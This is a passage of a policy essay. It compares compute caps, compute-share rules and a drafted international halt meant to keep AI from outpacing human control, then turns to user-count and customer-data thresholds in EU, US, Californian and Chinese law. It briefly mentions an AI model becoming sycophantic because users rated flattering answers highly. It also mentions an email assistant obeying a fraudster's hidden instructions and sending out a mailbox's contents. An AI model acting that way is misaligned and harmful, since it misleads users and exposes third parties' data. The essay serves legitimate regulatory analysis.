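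The cap would also miss the single user from the previous section who uses a million times the compute of an ordinary request on one problem. If the answer took an hour, the average rate would be 5.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, less than 1% of the cap.

Hardware controls can more easily enforce the shortcut, since a chip's speed and connections are visible from outside, while whether one computation depends on another often isn't. But a limit on clusters would be easy to get around. A chatbot company could spread its users over several separate clusters and lose almost nothing, because the conversations don't need to exchange data. Cooperating agents could do much the same, since they exchange mostly text, which an ordinary network can carry. The shortcut would therefore add together unrelated conversations and miss agents that cooperate between data centres.

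Aguirre's wording supports both readings, so a legislature would have to choose between them. He applies the limit to a system "of connected neural networks and other software", which suggests the causal definition, but his table of risk tiers prohibits any "model" that exceeds the rate.

Aguirre admits several other drawbacks. As chips get faster, a fixed limit will cover smaller clusters and eventually perhaps single chips. Better algorithms create the opposite problem, because they make a given amount of compute more dangerous. He cites image-recognition research in which the compute needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold each year. At that pace, 10^20 FLOP/s would do about a hundred times as much work after five years, and he accepts that a compute limit would then not stay useful for long. He also expects objections about privacy and surveillance, and doubts that the caps alone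 would prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the caps were quite low. He therefore adds liability and safety regulation, and describes the caps as a backstop.

### A minimum share for outside customers

The AI Futures Project is also worried about runaway progress, but focuses on how developers build AI. If AI systems automate AI research, each generation could speed up work on the next, and safety research might not keep up. Developers earn money from chips that run models for outside customers, but those chips do not directly contribute to AI research. The US government could slow the cycle by requiring leading developers to use a minimum share of their compute to serve outside customers.

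In the group's example, at least 70% would go to outside customers and 25% to safety research whose code and results the company publishes. That leaves 5% for everything else, including training new models, running experiments and using AI systems to help with research. The group thinks it makes sense to begin with a temporary pause and then move to these shares, or to start with them if catastrophic capabilities seem far enough away.

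A minimum of 100% amounts to a pause because training and research experiments also need compute. A company could keep selling its current models but could not train better ones, and it would have to leave idle any chips that were not serving customers. The paper describes two main weaknesses in such a pause. Companies could generate training data in advance to use once the pause ended, and engineers could keep making inference more efficient, so that the same chips did more work. A 100% minimum also leaves no compute for safety research, and an exception for it would require someone to separate safety work from work that makes models more capable.

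The proposal addresses that problem by requiring companies to publish everything they do with the 25%. Much AI research improves both safety and capability, and companies understand their own work better than regulators do. Under this rule, a company would pay the full cost of any capability research while its competitors shared the benefits. But researchers might then avoid using the company's latest code for fear of revealing it, which would make their safety work less relevant. The proposal is to start at about 5%, allow some redactions, and raise the share once the system produces safety progress without much capability progress.

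The proposed shares would require large changes. Anthropic spent at most about 34% of its compute budget on paying and free customers in the first half of 2026, and would probably have to double that share. Its remaining work would shrink from at least 66% of compute to 30%, and most of that work would be public.

The rule would still have left OpenAI with about 87,000 H100-equivalents for unrestricted work at the end of 2025, which is 5% of its 1.74 million. Running at a third of their rated speed, these could perform 10^26 operations, the training threshold in California and New York, in about three weeks. The rule would greatly reduce the number of experiments a company could run, but would still allow one large training run.

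A percentage cap also allows more research compute as the fleet grows. If a company's fleet grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's AI compute capacity recently did, 5% of it would equal 66% of the original fleet in less than three years. The proposal lists absolute limits as an alternative and would adjust the shares based on measurements of models' capabilities. A government could therefore respond to the growth, but it would have to keep tightening a percentage cap just to hold research compute steady.

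Limits on research compute may slow progress less than their size suggests. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past innovations and assesses how many developers could still have made under various compute caps. It finds that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. One illustrative cap would allow a developer only five H100s. The study does not test a minimum share of compute for customers, and past discoveries may be a poor guide to what automated researchers would need. Its findings still give reason to doubt that a 95% cut in unrestricted compute would slow progress by close to 95%.

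### How auditors would check the shares

Auditors from the government or an independent organisation would work inside the companies, with about as much access as privileged employees. They would check that compute reported as external inference really served outside customers. According to the proposal, interviewing whistleblowers and giving them legal protection might be enough if the penalties for cheating were harsh, but it would be better to have auditors as well.

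The obvious way to cheat is to outsource the research. A developer could sell access to another company, which would use the model to produce training data and sell the data back, and this would nominally be external inference. To prevent it, developers would agree not to buy AI-generated data, and not to train on customer data or any other records retained from external inference. Auditors would have to track data as well as compute to check these promises.

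Even with these promises, an outside customer may be an AI developer that uses the model to improve its own systems. That inference would count toward the 70%, although it would advance the research that the rule is supposed to slow.

A regulator would also have to decide whether the 70% applies to compute in use or to all installed chips. If it applies to compute in use, a company with too few customers can raise its external share by switching off research chips. If it applies to all installed chips, the company has to find more customers, perhaps by cutting prices or offering more free access. The rule could therefore increase the public's use of AI, along with any harms that result.

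The paper describes its proposals as tentative and says they were developed in about a week. Its main doubt is that a constant compute share would provide most of the extra time while AI systems were still relatively weak. It would rather slow development later, when mistakes would be more dangerous and AI systems could help more with safety research. In principle, the paper prefers a limit on risk itself, which independent assessors would estimate for each company, so that a company with good evidence of safety could move faster. But companies would press the assessors for favourable estimates, and a government could use the judgments to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares would apply equally to every leading developer, and cheating on them would be easier to prove.

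A rule that applied only in the US would also delay AI development for only a limited time, because the authors estimate that China would catch up in about a year if US development stopped. They are confident that strong measures should begin once AI can fully automate software engineering, and their median forecasts for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strong measures would help now, but all favour trying milder ones.

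### Existing models under the draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a halt to AI development that could last for decades. Under their draft, the US and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than the training compute of several models available in 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval. The draft sets no overall limit on inference, so people could keep using existing services such as ChatGPT.

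Inspectors would still have to monitor the chips, because chips used for inference can also train models. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Counting each H100 at 990 trillion operations per second, that is 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about a sixtieth of the capacity at which Aguirre's stricter verification begins. Inspectors could slow the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than inference does, at least with 2025 methods. They could also limit the chips' speed, but only to help tell inference from training. If they could not determine what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

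This lenient treatment of inference depends on existing models not being too dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, these models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. If someone trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, governments would have to control inference as well, which would require more invasive measures. Inspectors would need to find out what an existing model was working on, as well as whether a chip was training a new one. Scher and colleagues are unsure how hard that would be, and they use this as an argument for stopping soon.

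Developers have released much stronger models since August 2025, so a government that adopted the draft today could not simply rely on the original judgment that running existing models was safe enough.

Inference is harder to police than training, as the limit of 16 H100s shows. Chips below that limit would need two years to complete a banned training run. But 16 H100s operating at a third of their rated 8-bit speed could run about 40 to 1,000 of the agents in the earlier example, depending on how much input they had to recompute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also points out that because inference needs relatively few chips, checking what monitored chips are doing gives high confidence only if the checks cover virtually all the relevant clusters.

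The draft addresses some of this risk by restricting research. It would ban work that makes inference algorithms significantly better, even if nobody trained a new model, and the coalition's technical staff would watch for new prompting methods that make old models much more capable.

When MIRI explained the draft's thresholds on the forum LessWrong, readers' objections were about the training limits. One warned that officials might dismiss limits so far below the thresholds in EU and Californian law. A member of the team replied that the post was meant to supply the safety analysis, and that current regulators might also find it useful. Another reader thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough to build a superintelligence. He argued that, if so, no government could enforce a limit that low, so a plan should not depend on one. An H100 chip can perform that many operations in little more than a day.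 Enforcement would be at least as hard for inference, because a small group with a copy of a dangerous model would not need to train anything.

### The same chips under different rules

A company's ability to obey both Aguirre's cap and the AI Futures Project's minimum depends on how regulators count compute. If OpenAI had used 70% of its chips for customers at the end of 2025, those chips could have performed 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Counted as one cluster, they would exceed Aguirre's cap by a factor of 24, and OpenAI could not obey both rules. If regulators instead followed the causal graph, they would count each conversation separately, and OpenAI could easily obey both.

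The rules also differ on the 5% of chips that the AI Futures Project would leave for unrestricted work, which could perform 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s. If OpenAI ran all of these chips at full speed for agents working on a single research project, it would comply with the minimum for customers but exceed Aguirre's cap under either way of counting. The draft agreement would ban the project, whatever its size, if its purpose were to make general-purpose AI significantly more capable.

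All three proposals are meant to stop AI from advancing faster than people can control it, and for that purpose a busy chatbot matters much less than a coordinated group of agents doing AI research. A legislature might have other worries, such as fraud, bad advice or errors that reach a hundred million people. The 70% minimum would not address these and could make them worse by pushing companies to find more users. Aguirre's cap would help only as a side effect, and only if regulators counted whole clusters. Even then, a provider could avoid it by switching to a smaller model.

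## Counting a model's users

A legislature worried about large-scale harm could count a model's users instead of its compute. The EU's AI Act lists user numbers among the grounds for imposing its heaviest duties on a model, and several laws on online services apply only above a set number of users. The hard part is deciding who counts as a user, and companies have fought the European Commission over that in court.

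### Ten thousand business users

When the Commission considers designating a model individually, it has to take into account the criteria in *Annex XIII* of the Act. Most of them describe the model itself, such as its number of parameters or, in point (e), the tools it can use. Two concern users:

- Point (f) is whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach. The Commission must presume that it does once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it.
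- Point (g) is the number of registered end-users. The Act gives no figure for this.

The presumption in point (f) has weaker effects than the one at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, which by default requires the provider to notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties. The European Commission's *Article 52* (official online text as of July 2026) limits the duty to notify to models with high-impact capabilities. A provider that reaches 10,000 business customers does not have to report it. The Commission has to find out for itself, weigh the other criteria and decide whether to designate the model. If it does, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons.

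Ten thousand is also low for a popular product. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, uses the same figure, but it counts only business users who were active during the year and also requires 45 million monthly end-users. Annex XIII requires only that businesses have access. Suppose a cloud company with 50,000 European business customers adds a small model to its catalogue. On a literal reading, the model passes the threshold as soon as it is listed, before anyone has sent it a request. A narrower reading would count only businesses that signed up for that particular model, and the Annex does not settle which is right.

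The Commission could settle this by delegated act, which Article 52 lets it use to specify and update the criteria. It could also add a figure for end-users. However, Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported from an internal document that the Commission had de-prioritised the criteria for designating models with systemic risk. LexisNexis noted that this did not necessarily rule out new criteria in 2026. As of October 2026, the Commission does not appear to have designated any model because of its user numbers, though the only evidence for this is a lack of reports. Any designation should eventually appear in the list of systemic-risk models that the Act requires the Commission to publish.

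### What the Joint Research Centre's study means by reach

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan for turning these criteria into a working count. Outside experts wrote it for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service. As its editors warn, the study is not the Commission's position.

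The study defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. Someone interacts directly by giving the model an input that it responds to, for example by typing a question into a chatbot, uploading a document for analysis or calling the model from a program. People who read an article that a model wrote, or whose email passes through an AI spam filter, are only indirectly exposed and do not count. Röttger and colleagues exclude them because counting them would put nearly every internet user within reach of every major model, which would make the number useless to a regulator.

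The exclusion makes the count workable but leaves out many of the people a model can harm. If an insurer's 200 employees use a model to process two million claims a year, the model's reach is 200. A customer whose claim the model wrongly rejects is not counted, because the customer never used it. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that models in healthcare, finance or infrastructure may pose systemic risk because of where they are deployed, but their study does not address that question.

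Röttger and colleagues think reach matters mainly because of model bias, meaning a model's tendency to select or frame information in a certain way. A chatbot that always argued against AI regulation might sway a few of its users, but with millions of users it could shift public opinion. Their other examples are a model that reinforces gender stereotypes in creative writing, one that spreads American cultural norms, and one that misinforms people about climate change. None of these harms requires an especially capable model. They think such harms are almost certainly happening already, but that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe.

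Bias is a good reason to count users, but I don't think it is the main one. Security flaws and factual errors also do more harm as a model gains users, and that harm is more sudden than a slow drift in opinion and often easier to trace to one model. Counting each model's users separately can also miss a bias that several models share. If three developers train on much the same data and their models share a political slant, each model could stay below the threshold while the slant reached the whole population.

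The duties that follow from a designation don't fit bias very well either. Röttger and colleagues compared them with the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The draft's four main types of systemic risk all came from advanced capabilities, and it listed risks to democratic processes and non-discrimination only as further possibilities. They concluded that most of the duties were general enough to cover bias, since a provider could report tests for it alongside tests for dangerous capabilities. But a designated provider would also have to protect the model's parameters from theft, which doesn't help users who get slanted answers.

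The Act is also unclear on whether a model can be designated for its reach alone. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law, treats a model as a systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or a significant impact on the market due to its reach, but the binding definition describes systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. The provider of a very popular model with modest capabilities would presumably cite the definition, and the Commission would cite the Annex, which refers to "capabilities or an impact". Röttger and colleagues conclude only that reach may have a legal basis as one criterion among several.

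### From requests to a monthly total

People use models either through an interface, such as a website or an app, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The study proposes three measures:

- For interfaces that require registration, the provider counts registered users who send more than N requests to the model within a period T.
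- For interfaces without registration, it counts IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, that send more than N requests within T.
- For APIs, it counts users who make more than N requests to the model within T.

Röttger and colleagues suggest a month for T. They don't set N, but say it should be above 1, to exclude people who try a model once, and low enough to include casual users. They would count API users rather than API keys, the codes that give software access, because one user can create many keys and a key is not tied to one model. They also reject counting API requests, because one user can make many.

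An API count has an obvious gap. A company that builds a popular app on someone else's model is a single user of the API, whether the app has ten customers or ten million. The study's answer is to make the app company report too. Anyone who makes a model available to users counts as a provider, including cloud companies and businesses that run a model for their own staff. Each would send the regulator a file every month, with one line for each model. The regulator would then add up the figures:

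Reach of a model = sum over all providers of (registered users + IP addresses + API users)

The plan needs two thresholds. The first, for reporting, determines which companies have to send figures, based on how many people use any of their general-purpose models. Röttger and colleagues expect it to be in the thousands of users, which they think would bring in hundreds of providers. They prefer users to revenue or staff numbers because a small company can serve many people. A provider would keep reporting until it could show that it had fallen below the threshold. The second, the trigger, applies to one model's total users across all providers and would be much higher, probably in the millions. Reach above it would count as a relevant factor in assessing systemic risk but would not classify the model automatically.

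Both figures are guesses, as the authors more or less acknowledge, because nobody outside the companies knows how many Europeans use each model. The authors expect a few models to have many millions of users and many others to have very few. If so, the exact threshold matters less, since few models would be near it.

The plan's definition of a provider is also broader than the AI Act's. Under the Act, a model's provider is broadly the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A cloud company that only hosts another company's model may not qualify, yet the user total depends on its figures. Röttger and colleagues do not address whether the Commission could demand these figures under the Act, so the plan might need new legislation.

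The study also treats each dated release as a separate model, whereas the Commission groups versions that share a large pre-training run. If a chatbot's eight million users were spread evenly over four versions, each version would have two million, and the chatbot would reach a threshold of five million only if the regulator added the versions' users together. To do that, the regulator would need to know which versions shared a training run.

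### Why not downloads or surveys

Röttger and colleagues looked for figures that would not depend on companies' cooperation. Anyone can see how often people have downloaded an open model from the website Hugging Face, how many programmers have bookmarked its code or how often the press mentions it. None of these figures measures how many people used the model last month. A downloaded copy may run on a server with a million users or sit unused on a laptop. There are also no download counts for models that developers keep on their own servers, and companies could easily inflate social media mentions. A regulator could not use such figures to tell when a model had dropped back below the trigger, or how many of its users were in the EU.

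Surveys also fail, because people can usually name the chatbot they use but rarely know which model is behind it, let alone which version. Even if they knew, the regulator would have to question a large representative sample in every member state about once a month.

I find both arguments against using these methods as the main count convincing. But surveys could still help providers work out how many of their users are the same people, which they can't do on their own.

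### One model and three providers

Röttger and colleagues identify three ways their total could double-count users. A person may use the same model from two providers, or use both the interface and the API of one provider. They also count a company that builds an app on an API as an API user, in addition to all the users of its app. They judge the overall effect negligible but don't give an estimate.

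In a hypothetical test case, developer A offers a model through its own chatbot and an API. Cloud company B offers the same model only through an API. Company C runs a homework app on B's API. Each company reports its EU users for one month, with N set at five requests.

| Provider | Registered users | IP addresses | API users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (chatbot and API) | 2,400,000 | 300,000 | 40,000 | 2,740,000 |
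| B (API) | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| C (homework app) | 900,000 | 150,000 | 0 | 1,050,000 |
| Sum | 3,300,000 | 450,000 | 60,000 | 3,810,000 |

Suppose that 2,000 of the 60,000 API users are companies with their own apps, that 30,000 of A's API users also use its chatbot, and that two-thirds of the homework app's registered users also have an account with the chatbot. Suppose also that each person who doesn't register appears under three IP addresses, one at home, one at work or school and one on the phone network.

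| Source of double counting | Surplus in the count | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with their own apps | 2,000 | 0.05% |
| Chatbot and API at A | 30,000 | 0.8% |
| Chatbot at A and app at C | 600,000 | 15.7% |
| Several IP addresses for one person | 300,000 | 7.9% |
| All four | 932,000 | 24.5% |

The regulator's total is 3.81 million, but 2.88 million people used the model, so the count is about a third too high. Röttger and colleagues are right about the companies with their own apps, and nearly right about people who use both the interface and the API. They are wrong about people who use several providers if popular products share a model and an audience, as a chatbot and a homework app might. If a tenth of the homework app's registered users also used the chatbot, the overlap between the two products would fall to 90,000 people, or 2.4% of the total.

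An error of a third is harmless for most models. If the threshold were one million or ten million users, the regulator would reach the same conclusion about the model in the example from either the reported total or the true number. But if it were three million, the model would exceed it only because some users were counted twice, and its developer would have good reason to go to court.

The count can also be too low. Suppose another thousand small companies each run the model for 2,000 people, and the reporting threshold is 5,000. None has to report, so the total leaves out up to two million people, more than twice the surplus from double counting. Such undercounting is most likely with models that anyone can download. The study also applies N to each provider separately, so someone who sends four requests a month through each of three products makes twelve requests but appears in none of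 the counts. An office or school whose network shares one IP address may also be counted as one person.

Providers could remove much of the double counting by exchanging lists of scrambled email addresses, but the law would then require companies to compare their customer records. An occasional survey would be less intrusive. People may not know which model they use, but they can say whether they use both a certain chatbot and a certain homework app. The regulator could use their answers to estimate the overlap between the main products and correct the total.

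### One account with a thousand agents

The study assumes that an account with a provider represents either a person or a company whose own users someone else will report. Agents break that assumption. Suppose a marketing company opens one API account and runs a thousand agents through it, each making 2,000 requests a day. Together they make 60 million requests in a 30-day month. If people using the chatbot average 60 requests a month each, the agents make as many requests as a million people, but the company adds only one to the model's reach.

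The company might instead open an account for every agent, for example to track costs. The count would then rise to 1,000, although the agents did the same work. Neither figure measures the risk. If a law attached duties to the number of accounts, the company could merge accounts to avoid those duties.

The people the agents email are even harder to classify. If each agent emails 50 strangers a day, the agents contact up to 1.5 million people in a month. Recipients who only read the message are indirectly exposed, as if they had read an article that a model wrote. A recipient who replies gives the model an input and gets a response, so they interact with it directly under the study's definition. But that person has no account and sends no request to an interface or an API, so none of the three measures would include the exchange.

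A regulator could close part of this gap by asking companies how many outsiders their agents correspond with. This new count would be closer to the number of people a system affects than to the number who use it. User numbers work best for products where a person types and a model answers. Regulators can learn little from them about fleets of agents, and almost nothing about models with no outside users.

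### The 45 million threshold

The EU already has a user threshold in the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on illegal content and other harms online. The Act imposes extra duties on very large online platforms and very large online search engines, which are services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of the population. The figure is a six-month average, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Providers must publish their user figures at least twice a year, and the Commission designates the services that meet the threshold.

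On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot in the scheme, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. The Commission had been checking whether the law covered ChatGPT since at least October 2025, judging by a Euractiv report cited in *Between Search and Platform* (2026). It also designated Reddit and Roblox as platforms on the same day. The three designations brought the number of designated services to 28, by the count in Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

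OpenAI reported an average of about 159.1 million monthly users in the six months to March 2026, three and a half times the threshold, so it would still have been well over if it had counted every person twice. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) points out that the designation rests on the companies' own figures. However, a company has little reason to overstate a number that brings it more regulation.

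It is less clear what the number measures. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU*, OpenAI reported the number for ChatGPT search, the function that looks things up on the web, but the designation names ChatGPT. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many questions about the designation to be answered only as the Commission starts to supervise the service.

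The new duties begin by January 2027. According to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, they include assessing and reducing what the DSA also calls systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) adds that OpenAI could be fined for failing to comply. These duties apply to a service, whichever models run it. The designation therefore stays in place if OpenAI replaces the model behind ChatGPT, and users of another company's app built on the same model do not count towards ChatGPT's total.

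Counting a service's users has advantages for a regulator concerned with what reaches the public. The company knows who uses its product, nobody has to collect figures from hundreds of hosts, and a new version does not reset the count. But a flaw in a model can spread through a thousand small services, each with far fewer than 45 million users.

### Who counts as a user in court

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, was the first company to challenge the DSA in court. It sells its own goods and lets other merchants sell through its site under a partner programme. Only the partner programme counts as an online platform under the Act. The Commission counted more than 83 million users. Zalando claimed about 30 million, based on the partner programme's share of sales. That figure would have kept it below the threshold.

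In September 2025, the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, sided with the Commission. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025), the law counts everyone who was exposed to the merchants' information, whether or not they bought anything. Zalando couldn't tell which of its visitors had seen that information, partly because a single product page could serve both Zalando and an outside seller, so the Commission could treat all 83 million as exposed. Courthouse News wrote that just seeing a product page makes someone an active recipient, the DSA's term for a user. Zalando told RTÉ that it would appeal.

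The DSA counts people who only look at a page, whereas Röttger and colleagues count only those who send the model something, so an AI law that just said "users" would leave room for a dispute over tens of millions of people. The court also resolved the uncertainty against Zalando because the company could not separate its users. Many AI products pass each request to one of several models. If a provider had no record of who used which model, a regulator following the same reasoning could count every user toward every model. That would give providers a strong incentive to keep records, although nobody has tested the argument under the AI Act.

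Meta and TikTok went to court over the fee that designated services pay for their supervision. The fee depends on user numbers, and the Commission found that it could not compare the companies' figures. The companies had used different methods and data of varying precision, and some claimed confidentiality. So the Commission made its own estimates with a common method, using data from two market research firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb.

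In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court accepted much of this. It found that the Commission had good reason to doubt that the companies' methods were consistent, and that the law allowed the Commission to use a common method and outside data. But the court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had put the method in an annex to each one instead of in a delegated act, which requires it to consult national experts and allows the European Parliament and the member states' governments to object. The court also held that the number of active recipients must mean the same thing throughout the DSA, whether it is used for designation or for fees.

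The companies did not get their money back straight away. The annulled decisions stay in effect for up to twelve months after the judgments become final, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025). MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026) reports that the Commission then appealed in both cases. By March 2026, Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and the video site Stripchat had brought new cases over the fees, objecting partly to how the Commission measures users, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026).

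TikTok had also complained that people who used several devices were counted more than once, according to the news aggregator Particle.news. The General Court annulled the decision on other grounds and did not rule on the calculation. The DSA offers only limited guidance on counting users. Under recital 77, providers should count a person only once, "where possible", if they use both a website and an app. Providers may, but need not, leave out bots if they can do so without extra tracking.

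The fee cases cast doubt on the JRC study's plan, which expects providers to have good figures already and adds them together to get a total. The Commission had only a few dozen DSA services to compare, most of them run by large companies with experienced data teams, and still found their numbers too inconsistent to use for dividing up a fee. The study's plan would involve hundreds of providers. A law can reduce the problem by fixing N, T and the treatment of unregistered users in advance. If the courts apply the same reasoning to the AI Act, the Commission would probably have to set out those details in a delegated act, but its work on the criteria for designating models was among the things it de-prioritised in February 2026.

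Outside estimates would be of limited help. Sensor Tower and Similarweb can estimate how many people open an app or visit a website, but they can't see which model answers their questions.

### Lower thresholds in California and China

California and China have set much lower thresholds for particular kinds of AI service. California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies that produce a generative AI system with more than one million monthly visitors or users, if the system is accessible in the state. These companies must offer a free tool for checking whether their system made or altered an image, video or sound recording, and must mark such content as artificial. The legislature passed the law in 2024 and later postponed its start to August 2026.

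The wording is broad. "Visitors" includes people who open a page and leave without asking for anything, and the law does not require the million to be in California. A system with 990,000 users in Europe and 10,001 in California would be covered. The threshold spares small developers the cost of the tools, and a rough count is good enough for that purpose.

China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 for AI services that imitate human personalities and form emotional relationships with their users. Under the draft, a provider would have to carry out a security assessment once it had one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The final rules followed in 2026 and may set different figures. A low threshold makes sense because a companion chatbot can do serious harm to a fairly small number of dependent users.

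The draft's two figures also show why it matters whether a regulator counts registered or active users. Registrations accumulate, so an app that people have largely abandoned can still have a million of them, while its active users fall as soon as people lose interest. Annex XIII refers only to registered users. That suits a regulator that wants a stable number, but it may keep a product on the list after most people have stopped using it and leave out a popular one that needs no registration.

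| Rule or proposal | What it counts | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex XIII (f) | Registered EU business users with access to a model | 10,000 | Presumed market impact, which the Commission weighs |
| AI Act, Annex XIII (g) | Registered end-users of a model | None | One factor in a designation |
| Röttger and colleagues | People who send a model more than N requests a month | Probably millions | One factor in a designation |
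| Digital Services Act | Average monthly EU users of a service | 45 million | Risk assessments and other extra duties |
| California | Monthly visitors or users of a system | Over 1 million | Detection tool and marking of content |
| China (draft) | Registered or monthly active users of a service | 1 million or 100,000 | Security assessment |

### When the number is known

Heim and Koessler object that nobody knows user numbers before release, which is true of a start-up with a new product but much less true of a company that puts a new model into a product people already use. If a chatbot has 12 million European users and its provider makes a new model the default for everyone, the provider knows in advance that the model will have about 12 million users by the end of its first month. A law could require the provider to notify the regulator before the switch if the product's existing audience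 is above the user threshold.

Averaging can remove this advantage. A six-month average works for a service like ChatGPT, which lasts for years. But the new model in the example would average two million users after one month and four million after two, and would not pass a trigger of five million until the third. By then the provider may be preparing to replace it. The monthly figures that Röttger and colleagues propose would show all 12 million users in the first report.

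Monthly figures fluctuate more, however, and a model near the threshold could move in and out of regulation as use drops during school holidays. The DSA avoids this by ending a designation only after a service has stayed below the threshold for a full year. A rule for models could start the duties after a single month above the threshold and end them only after several months below it, or when the provider withdraws the model.

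## Customer data as a trigger for regulation

If a firm connects an AI assistant to its mailbox, a count of users might include 20 employees but leave out tens of thousands of customers whose messages the assistant reads. A regulator could base a threshold on the customers' data instead, as privacy law already does. But "use of customer data" can mean that a system reads the data, that the provider stores it, or that the provider trains later models on it, and each creates a different risk.

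### Reading, storing and training

A system reads data to carry out a task. The mailbox assistant has to read a complaint to answer it, and it might keep nothing after replying. The main danger is disclosure, which deleting the data afterwards does not undo. The assistant might attach one customer's medical report to a reply to another customer, or follow instructions that a fraudster hid in an email and send out the contents of the mailbox.

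Stored data stays with the provider after the task, for example in logs or in a memory the assistant uses later. Storage makes disclosure worse, because a thief can take years of messages at once. It also makes profiling possible. Someone with several years of a customer's emails can work out that she is ill or running out of money, even if no single email shows it.

When a provider trains a model on customer data, the model may start to behave differently from the version that evaluators tested before release. It might reproduce a passage from someone's email, or flatter people because earlier users rated flattering answers highly. The volume of data is a poor guide to this risk, since a few thousand ratings can change a model's behavior more than millions of routine emails. Deleting the emails doesn't remove what the model has learned from them.

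None of the AI laws discussed so far uses the volume of customer data as a trigger, and no other AI-specific law appears to. The closest criterion is the quality or size of a model's dataset, in Annex XIII of the AI Act, but it covers the data used to build the model, whether or not that data came from customers. Numerical thresholds for customer data are currently in privacy and security law.

### Thresholds in data law

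Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must assess the risks in advance if it processes health data, political opinions or other specially protected data on a "large scale". If such processing is one of its core activities, it must also appoint a data protection officer. The regulation doesn't define "large scale" or set a number, though a recital excludes an individual doctor or lawyer who handles the data of patients or clients. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, companies should consider the number of people the data concern, the amount and variety of data, how long the processing lasts and the geographic area it covers. This test can catch a product that holds a great deal of data about a few people, which a threshold based only on the number of people would miss, but companies can't always tell in advance whether the rules apply to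 them.

California requires risk assessments and cybersecurity audits, but sets numerical thresholds for only one of these duties. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments*. The final text drops the words "artificial intelligence", which appeared in earlier drafts, but Goodwin still expects the rules to affect AI considerably (*California's New Privacy and Cybersecurity Regulations*, 2025).

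Under California's privacy rules, the type of activity determines whether a business must do a risk assessment. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Risk Assessment Regulations*, a 2024 fact sheet, listed selling personal information and processing sensitive information among the triggers, and the final rules kept this approach. The final rules also require an assessment when a business processes personal information to train certain systems, including ones that recognise faces or make important decisions about people. A business covered by the state's privacy law must therefore assess such a project even if it uses data on only 500 people. Much of the assessment overlaps with one done under the GDPR, according to Littler's *California Risk Assessments*.

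The audit rules do use data volume. Under the main test, described in *California Finalizes Pivotal CCPA Regulations on AI, Cyber Audits, and Risk Governance*, a business needs an annual audit if its revenue exceeds about 26.6 million dollars and, in the preceding calendar year, it processed the personal information of at least 250,000 consumers or households, or the sensitive information of at least 50,000 consumers. Some summaries still give the revenue figure as 25 million dollars, but Jackson Lewis explains that this was the amount before a January 2025 adjustment. A business that earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information needs an audit regardless of how many people's data it holds, according to Mondaq's *Understanding CCPA Cybersecurity Audits*. The first audit period begins on 1 January 2027, according to Data Protection Report's *Getting Ready for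 California's New Cybersecurity Audit Requirements* (2026).

These duties apply to the business that decides why and how to use the data. An AI provider that only reads mail on a customer's instructions generally doesn't make that decision. Suppose a thousand firms, each with 40,000 Californian customers, connect the same assistant to their mailboxes. The assistant reads the data of up to 40 million people, but each firm is far below the threshold of 250,000.

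The US Justice Department uses the most detailed set of figures. Its rule, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data* (2025), bans or restricts deals that would give access to bulk sensitive data about Americans to certain countries, including China and Russia, or to people and companies with ties to them. The definition of "bulk", reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 202.205*, adds up all the data involved in deals between the same two parties over the preceding 12 months, so splitting the data into small batches does not avoid the threshold. Occidental College's *DOJ Sensitive Data Rule* lists the thresholds for health and financial data, and Constangy's *What the Sensitive Data Rule means for "bulk data"* gives the one for identifiers, such as names linked to Social Security numbers.

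| Rule | What it counts | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Specially protected data | "Large scale", with no figure |
| California, risk assessments | Type of activity | None |
| California, audits | Consumers or households | 250,000 a year, plus the revenue test |
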